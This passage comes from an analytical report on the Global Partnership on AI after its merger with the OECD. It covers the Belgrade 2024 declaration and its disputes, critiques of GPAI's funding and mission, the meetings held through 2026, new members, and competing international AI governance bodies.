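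The new Plenary first met in Paris in November 2024, with India and the Slovak Republic as co-chairs. India chaired GPAI at the time, and the Slovak Republic led the OECD's working party on AI governance. The secretariat presented a draft work plan for 2025 with around 20 projects, including one on AI agents that the Tokyo centre would manage. Some OECD countries objected to how the plan would be adopted and to its timetable, so members postponed the final version, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2024). The ministers who met in Belgrade three weeks later heard only a preliminary outline of the projects.

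### Belgrade, 3-4 December 2024

Serbia hosted the first full summit after the merger, and its science minister, Jelena Begović, chaired the Council. Serbian organisers counted more than 130 delegates and 1,000 experts, according to the Serbian Ministry of Science, Technological Development and Innovation's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit opened in Belgrade* (2024). Tanjug's *Begovic* (2024) reported that 45 countries attended the ministerial summit, but GPAI's record of the Council session lists heads of delegation from 36 countries and the EU, five of them online. New Zealand and Spain were among the eight members missing from the list.

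The declaration that GPAI (2024) published is mostly about the partnership itself. In its main paragraphs, the members:

- affirm that they will continue to analyse AI and develop good practice on a long list of subjects, including jobs, data protection, intellectual property, environmental effects, agriculture, biotechnology and the gap between rich and poor countries
- call on companies, universities, unions and other organisations to work with them
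- support the spread of information about GPAI's work, so that all countries can benefit from it
- look forward to admitting new members, including developing and emerging economies, that share the OECD AI Principles
- acknowledge France's preparations for an AI Action Summit in February 2025 and look forward to contributing
- affirm that they will keep talking to one another through GPAI
- commit themselves to meet again in Bratislava

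Only the last of these is specific enough for an outsider to check. The text has no equivalent of the 2023 promises to adopt expert projects and to advance safe AI at home. It also describes AI's risks in general terms, although in July ministers had named malicious use, harmful bias and threats to children's wellbeing.

The preamble suggests that members had not yet settled the merger among themselves. They confirm in it that the official name is GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", five months after agreeing to keep that name. They also support Serbia's "continued effort to drive consensus" on the new model.

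The clearest disagreement in Belgrade was about UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. In July 2024 ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to both it and the OECD's own recommendation, but the Belgrade draft left out UNESCO's. When someone suggested adding a reference during the Council session, Begović replied that "the membership was not fully aligned" and proposed keeping the text that negotiators had agreed. Begović also stressed that GPAI would continue working with UNESCO, whose representative was on the list of participants.

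The record does not name the governments on either side. The 16 countries that joined through the merger had not been party to the July text, so the objection may have come from one of them, or an older member may have changed its mind. Under the consensus rule, one objection was enough to keep wording out. The Belgrade preamble recalls the July declaration as a whole, so the members did not formally withdraw the July commitment. But the OECD AI Principles were now the only AI standard the ministers cited by name.

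One unnamed delegation accepted the text but stated for the record that it would interpret "gender" as defined in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The statute defines gender as the two sexes, male and female, within the context of society.

All delegations supported the declaration on 4 December, but they could not yet adopt it because one had asked for more time to complete its internal approvals. The Council agreed that the text would count as adopted once all delegations had completed theirs. GPAI's record does not include the delegation's name, but Begović told reporters that it was the EU, according to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia dedicated partner in advancement, application of artificial intelligence*.

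The delay seems to have been procedural. The Austrian Parliament's *Note on the Commission's intention to negotiate and endorse the Declaration* (2024) lists a note of 18 November in which the European Commission put its plan to EU member states. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Ministerial Declaration of the Summit* (2024) gave governments from 18 December until noon on the 19th to vote, and all voted in favour. On 26 December, Serbia announced that the declaration had been adopted with the consent of 44 member states and the EU. In July, by contrast, ministers had announced the merger without waiting for the EU.

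## Criticism of the summits and what happened after the merger

In September 2024, two months after ministers announced the merger, Andrew Wyckoff wrote a commentary for Brookings, a Washington think tank, on why GPAI had struggled. He blamed its structure, budget and mission, and expected the merger to fix all three.

Wyckoff knew the partnership well but was not a neutral judge of it, since he used to direct the OECD work on AI that he praises as a "proven track record." According to his Brookings profile, he spent more than a decade as the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, and in that post he oversaw both the creation of its working party on AI and the hosting of GPAI. He retired in July 2023, according to his OECD profile, the same year that members failed to agree on a new hosting arrangement.

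### Control, money and mission

Wyckoff argues that Canada and France liked the legal and administrative convenience of the OECD but wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. Their centres in Montreal and Paris organised all the substantive work. Other countries and the OECD had no clear way to contribute, so members came to feel that the two founders controlled GPAI.

Formally, the founders had no more say than other members, but the experts relied on the founders' centres for staff. Japan may have drawn the same conclusion as Wyckoff when it proposed and paid for a centre of its own.

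The merger has reduced the founders' control of GPAI, because the OECD secretariat now drafts its official reports. Much of the founders' influence has therefore passed to the OECD rather than to the other members. The chair is better evidence that control has spread, because a country outside the OECD has held or shared it every year since the merger: India in 2024, Serbia in 2025 and Singapore in 2026.

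Wyckoff's second complaint is about money. Governments can fund an international organisation like the OECD fairly easily, but find it nearly impossible to fund another government's institute, so the working groups depended on Canada and France. To attract members, the founders had also let them expect contributions to be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff came and went, and the early momentum faded. Wyckoff estimates that a body of this kind needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

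GPAI's total funding may not have been far short of that amount. The old fee of EUR 54,000 would have raised about EUR 1.6 million a year if all 29 members had paid it. Canada and Quebec had promised the Montreal centre C$15 million over five years, or a little over US$2 million a year. Together these come to nearly US$4 million a year, not counting the Paris centre. The larger problem was probably that the money was split between separate budgets and most members could pay into only one of them.

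The merger solved this for the secretariat, which now draws mainly on the OECD's core budget. The eight members outside the OECD owe EUR 20,000 each, or EUR 160,000 in total, so their fees matter very little to GPAI's finances. The centres are no better off, since each still depends on its own government.

Wyckoff considers the confusion over GPAI's mission the most fundamental problem. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy and take part in international policymaking. Governments, including those of the United States and some large European countries, insisted from the start that policy was theirs to settle at places like the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to produce practical tools, under the slogan "from policy to practice". Wyckoff writes that the experts grew frustrated and produced little that was useful.

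He quotes none of these experts, but GPAI's history supports his account of the misunderstanding. Macron invited the experts to guide governments on regulation in 2021, but a year later ministers only took note of their policy recommendations. The founders had encouraged the wrong expectation, since France said in 2019 that the new body would propose guidelines for the development of AI.

The criticism that the experts produced little of use is weaker. Wyckoff does not discuss any GPAI reports, while Britain thought one climate recommendation worth funding, and a study for Japan's economy ministry found that the reports were improving. Wyckoff compares GPAI with the OECD, which in the same years produced a definition of AI, a system for classifying AI systems and a way to track AI incidents. The comparison of results is fair, but the OECD had permanent staff, while GPAI's experts worked a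 few hours a month.

In Belgrade, the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, described a broader mission for the merged partnership. In the speech, published as OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), he listed "developing policy standards and guidance" among its tasks, alongside evidence and good practice. That is close to what the experts had hoped for in 2020, although governments still have the final word on it.

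Wyckoff credits GPAI's diplomacy, calling the near doubling of its membership, from 15 to 29, its "most demonstrable success", and a considerable one when international cooperation was in trouble. India, Brazil and Senegal joined although they had no obligation to accept principles written by a group of mostly rich countries. But membership committed them to very little, so the growth is better evidence of GPAI's appeal than of its effect on national policy.

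### China, non-binding texts and visibility

China has never belonged to GPAI. This was partly deliberate, since the United States joined in part to build a coalition to isolate China. One objection is that a partnership without one of the two leading AI powers cannot decide how the world develops AI.

The best reply is that small groups of like-minded countries can agree on something first and others can adopt it later. Wyckoff points out that G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017 led to the OECD AI Principles, which became the basis for the G20's principles. China, as a G20 member, therefore accepted a text that began in a group it did not belong to. Wyckoff expected the merged GPAI to be diverse enough to escape the charge of exclusiveness and "small enough to be agile". The Belgrade summit casts doubt on its agility, because forty-four countries and the EU, deciding by consensus, could not agree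 to mention a UNESCO text that ministers had endorsed five months earlier.

GPAI's declarations are not binding, like the OECD AI Principles, the Hiroshima code of conduct and the declarations of the larger AI summits. GPAI's particular weakness has been follow-up. It does not seem to have published any account of which governments kept their 2023 promise to adopt suitable expert projects. The OECD now has an index of countries' progress in carrying out its AI recommendation, according to the website that hosts its blog post *Inside AI risk management*. Every GPAI member has committed to the values in that recommendation, so the index is closer to a check on members than anything in the ministers' declarations.

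Opinions differ on how prominent GPAI was. Wyckoff thinks the lack of useful results reduced its visibility. An essay published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, calls GPAI "perhaps the international organization concerning AI with the strongest state-level support". The essay was written when GPAI had 29 members. Both views can be right, because an organisation can have strong government support and still be little known outside government.

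### Meetings since Belgrade

Ministers next met in Paris around the time of the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. France hosted the meeting with Serbia and Slovakia, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*, and Macron, Trudeau and Cormann presented the conclusions. Ivan was a minister from Romania, which does not belong to GPAI, and the audience of more than 50 ministers included guests from other OECD and EU countries. The meeting did not produce a ministerial declaration, but it showed that GPAI could still attract senior politicians, at least when they were already coming to Paris for the summit.

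The next Council was due to meet in Bratislava at the end of 2025, according to GPAI (2025). In May, Slovakia gave other EU governments the details in the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). The summit would take place on 25 and 26 November under the heading "Putting the Partnership into action". The first day would cover AI capabilities, computing power, energy and cooling, and the second would cover investment, safety, agriculture and jobs. Ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" welcoming recent work and setting the direction for 2026. Michal Ilko, an official at Slovakia's informatization ministry, promoted the summit at a technology conference, according to ITAPA's *Opening speech*.

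A large meeting on AI did take place in Bratislava that week, but it was about education and did not include a GPAI Council. STVR's *BratislavAI Forum 2025* (2025) reports that Slovakia's education ministry and the OECD organised it at Bratislava Castle, with participants from more than 40 countries. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, gives the dates as 24 to 26 November and lists three events: a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education, and an OECD forum on the future of education and skills. TASR's *President* (2025), a news agency report, lists the same three.

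The GPAI Council probably did not meet in Bratislava that November. As of June 2026, the OECD's list of ministerial texts, *GPAI Declarations*, still ended with Belgrade. In December 2025 Slovakia's informatization ministry published a long plan for AI, MIRRI SR's *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* (2025), which mentions the country's role in GPAI but no summit. Neither GPAI nor Slovakia appears to have announced a cancellation or postponement, so the reason is unclear.

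The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea chaired the meeting, and Digital Today (2026) reports that their countries hold the chair throughout 2026. The session was closed to the public and lasted two and a half hours, according to the OECD's *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). It appears to be the most recent Council meeting.

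Instead of a declaration, the meeting ended with a short summary by the co-chairs. This was quicker, since nobody had to wait for governments to approve a text, as in Belgrade. But a summary records what ministers said and commits none of them to anything. According to GPAI, the ministers' priorities were:

- better tracking of public policy, and live data on computing capacity and investment
- wider participation in the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process
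- further analysis of new developments, including AI agents
- more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue for trustworthy AI
- a policy toolkit, which GPAI would develop together with countries outside the partnership
- a study of AI's effects on agriculture and other sectors

The list is much more practical than the Belgrade declaration, and it partly supports Wyckoff's prediction that the merger would clarify GPAI's mission. Outsiders can check whether a database or a toolkit exists. GPAI's own contribution is harder to judge, because the OECD was collecting tools for trustworthy AI before the merger and might have done several of these things alone.

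The ministers were more confident. They praised the "success of the integrated partnership" and said that GPAI had connected research and policy. The summary gives no example of a government that changed a policy because of GPAI's work.

### New members and applicants

Ministers in New Delhi welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, the first countries to join since the merger. By July 2026 the OECD listed 46 member countries and the EU. Malta's entry changed less because it already belonged to the EU. Saudi Arabia became GPAI's first Arab member, but it is an absolute monarchy, and ministers meeting in Tokyo had committed themselves to democracy. The current membership conditions require countries to take a proactive role in promoting responsible AI "grounded in human rights". Every member had to accept that Saudi Arabia met these conditions, but the co-chairs' summary does not explain how the members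 judged this.

Kazakhstan has also been trying to join GPAI. Its digital minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, announced this at the Paris ministerial meeting in February 2025, according to El.kz's *Kazakhstan intends to join Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. An Astana Times article from June 2026, *Kazakhstan Joins Global AI Partnership to Advance Trusted International Cooperation* (Raimbekova, 2026), is about a different group, the AI Opportunity Partnership, despite its headline. *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (Government of Kazakhstan, 2026) records that Madiyev signed that group's joint statement in Washington on 25 June, with the support of the US State Department. A week later, Kazakhstan was still not on the OECD's list of GPAI members.

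The Government of Croatia's *Minister Habijan attends meeting on joining Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* shows that Croatia has discussed membership. Countries evidently still want to join, but GPAI does not publish a timetable for its decisions.

### GPAI among other international AI processes

Few international bodies dealt with AI when Canada and France first proposed a study group in 2018, but GPAI is now one of many.

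| Process | Who takes part | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI | 46 countries and the EU, with more than 500 experts | Shared evidence, policy advice and practical tools |
| AI summits since Bletchley Park (2023) | Governments, companies and researchers whom the host invites | Political attention and voluntary pledges |
| Hiroshima AI Process | The G7, other supporting countries and AI developers | A code of conduct, with public reports by developers |
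| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Independent scientists on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Reviews of research and worldwide discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, including China, and later signatories | Cooperation and global governance from a permanent base in Shanghai |

The AI summits have taken over much of the political role that GPAI's founders wanted. China attended the first at Bletchley Park, and companies made safety commitments at the second, in Seoul. GPAI's ministers have held both of their meetings since Belgrade alongside one of these summits, which gives them a better audience but makes GPAI a side event. GPAI's advantage is continuity, because the AI summits change host and theme each time, while its secretariat can keep up a database or finish a report after the ministers meet.

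The Hiroshima AI Process is narrower than GPAI and asks more of companies. Developers of advanced AI report in a common format how they manage risks, so that others can compare their answers. The OECD runs this reporting framework and is already analysing reports under a second version. The process is therefore more a useful project for GPAI to support than a competitor, and the ministers in New Delhi wanted to make it easier to use.

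The UN has set up its own bodies. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the Global Dialogue as a platform for governments and others. The same resolution created the scientific panel, which is closer than GPAI has ever been to the climate-style panel that Canada and France had in mind. Wyckoff had advised the UN to bring existing groups together rather than build a new organisation. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which Wyckoff co-wrote, similarly argues that governments should enlarge the network of separate bodies instead of centralising it, because only such a network can keep up with the speed of AI development. On that view, GPAI does not need to do everything, and overlap is acceptable for the sake of flexibility. The argument is less reassuring for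 small governments, which have to find the staff to attend all the meetings.

China has instead built a new organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the signatories, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Senegal is GPAI's only African member. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body that will uphold the UN Charter and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

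It is too early to say what the organisation will do, but it can clearly attract GPAI's members and applicants. Brazil and Serbia, the host of the Belgrade summit, are founders. Kazakhstan is also a founder, according to kt.kz's *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Within a month, Kazakhstan had joined a US-backed AI partnership and a Chinese-led one, while GPAI had still not admitted it. The American statement had 35 supporters by then, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

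GPAI's founders also use other formats. On 9 November 2026, Canada and France signed a declaration on AI safety with Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and publish the results that are not sensitive. Companies can advise GPAI but cannot join it or adopt its declarations, and a promise to test advanced models is worth little unless the companies that build them take part.
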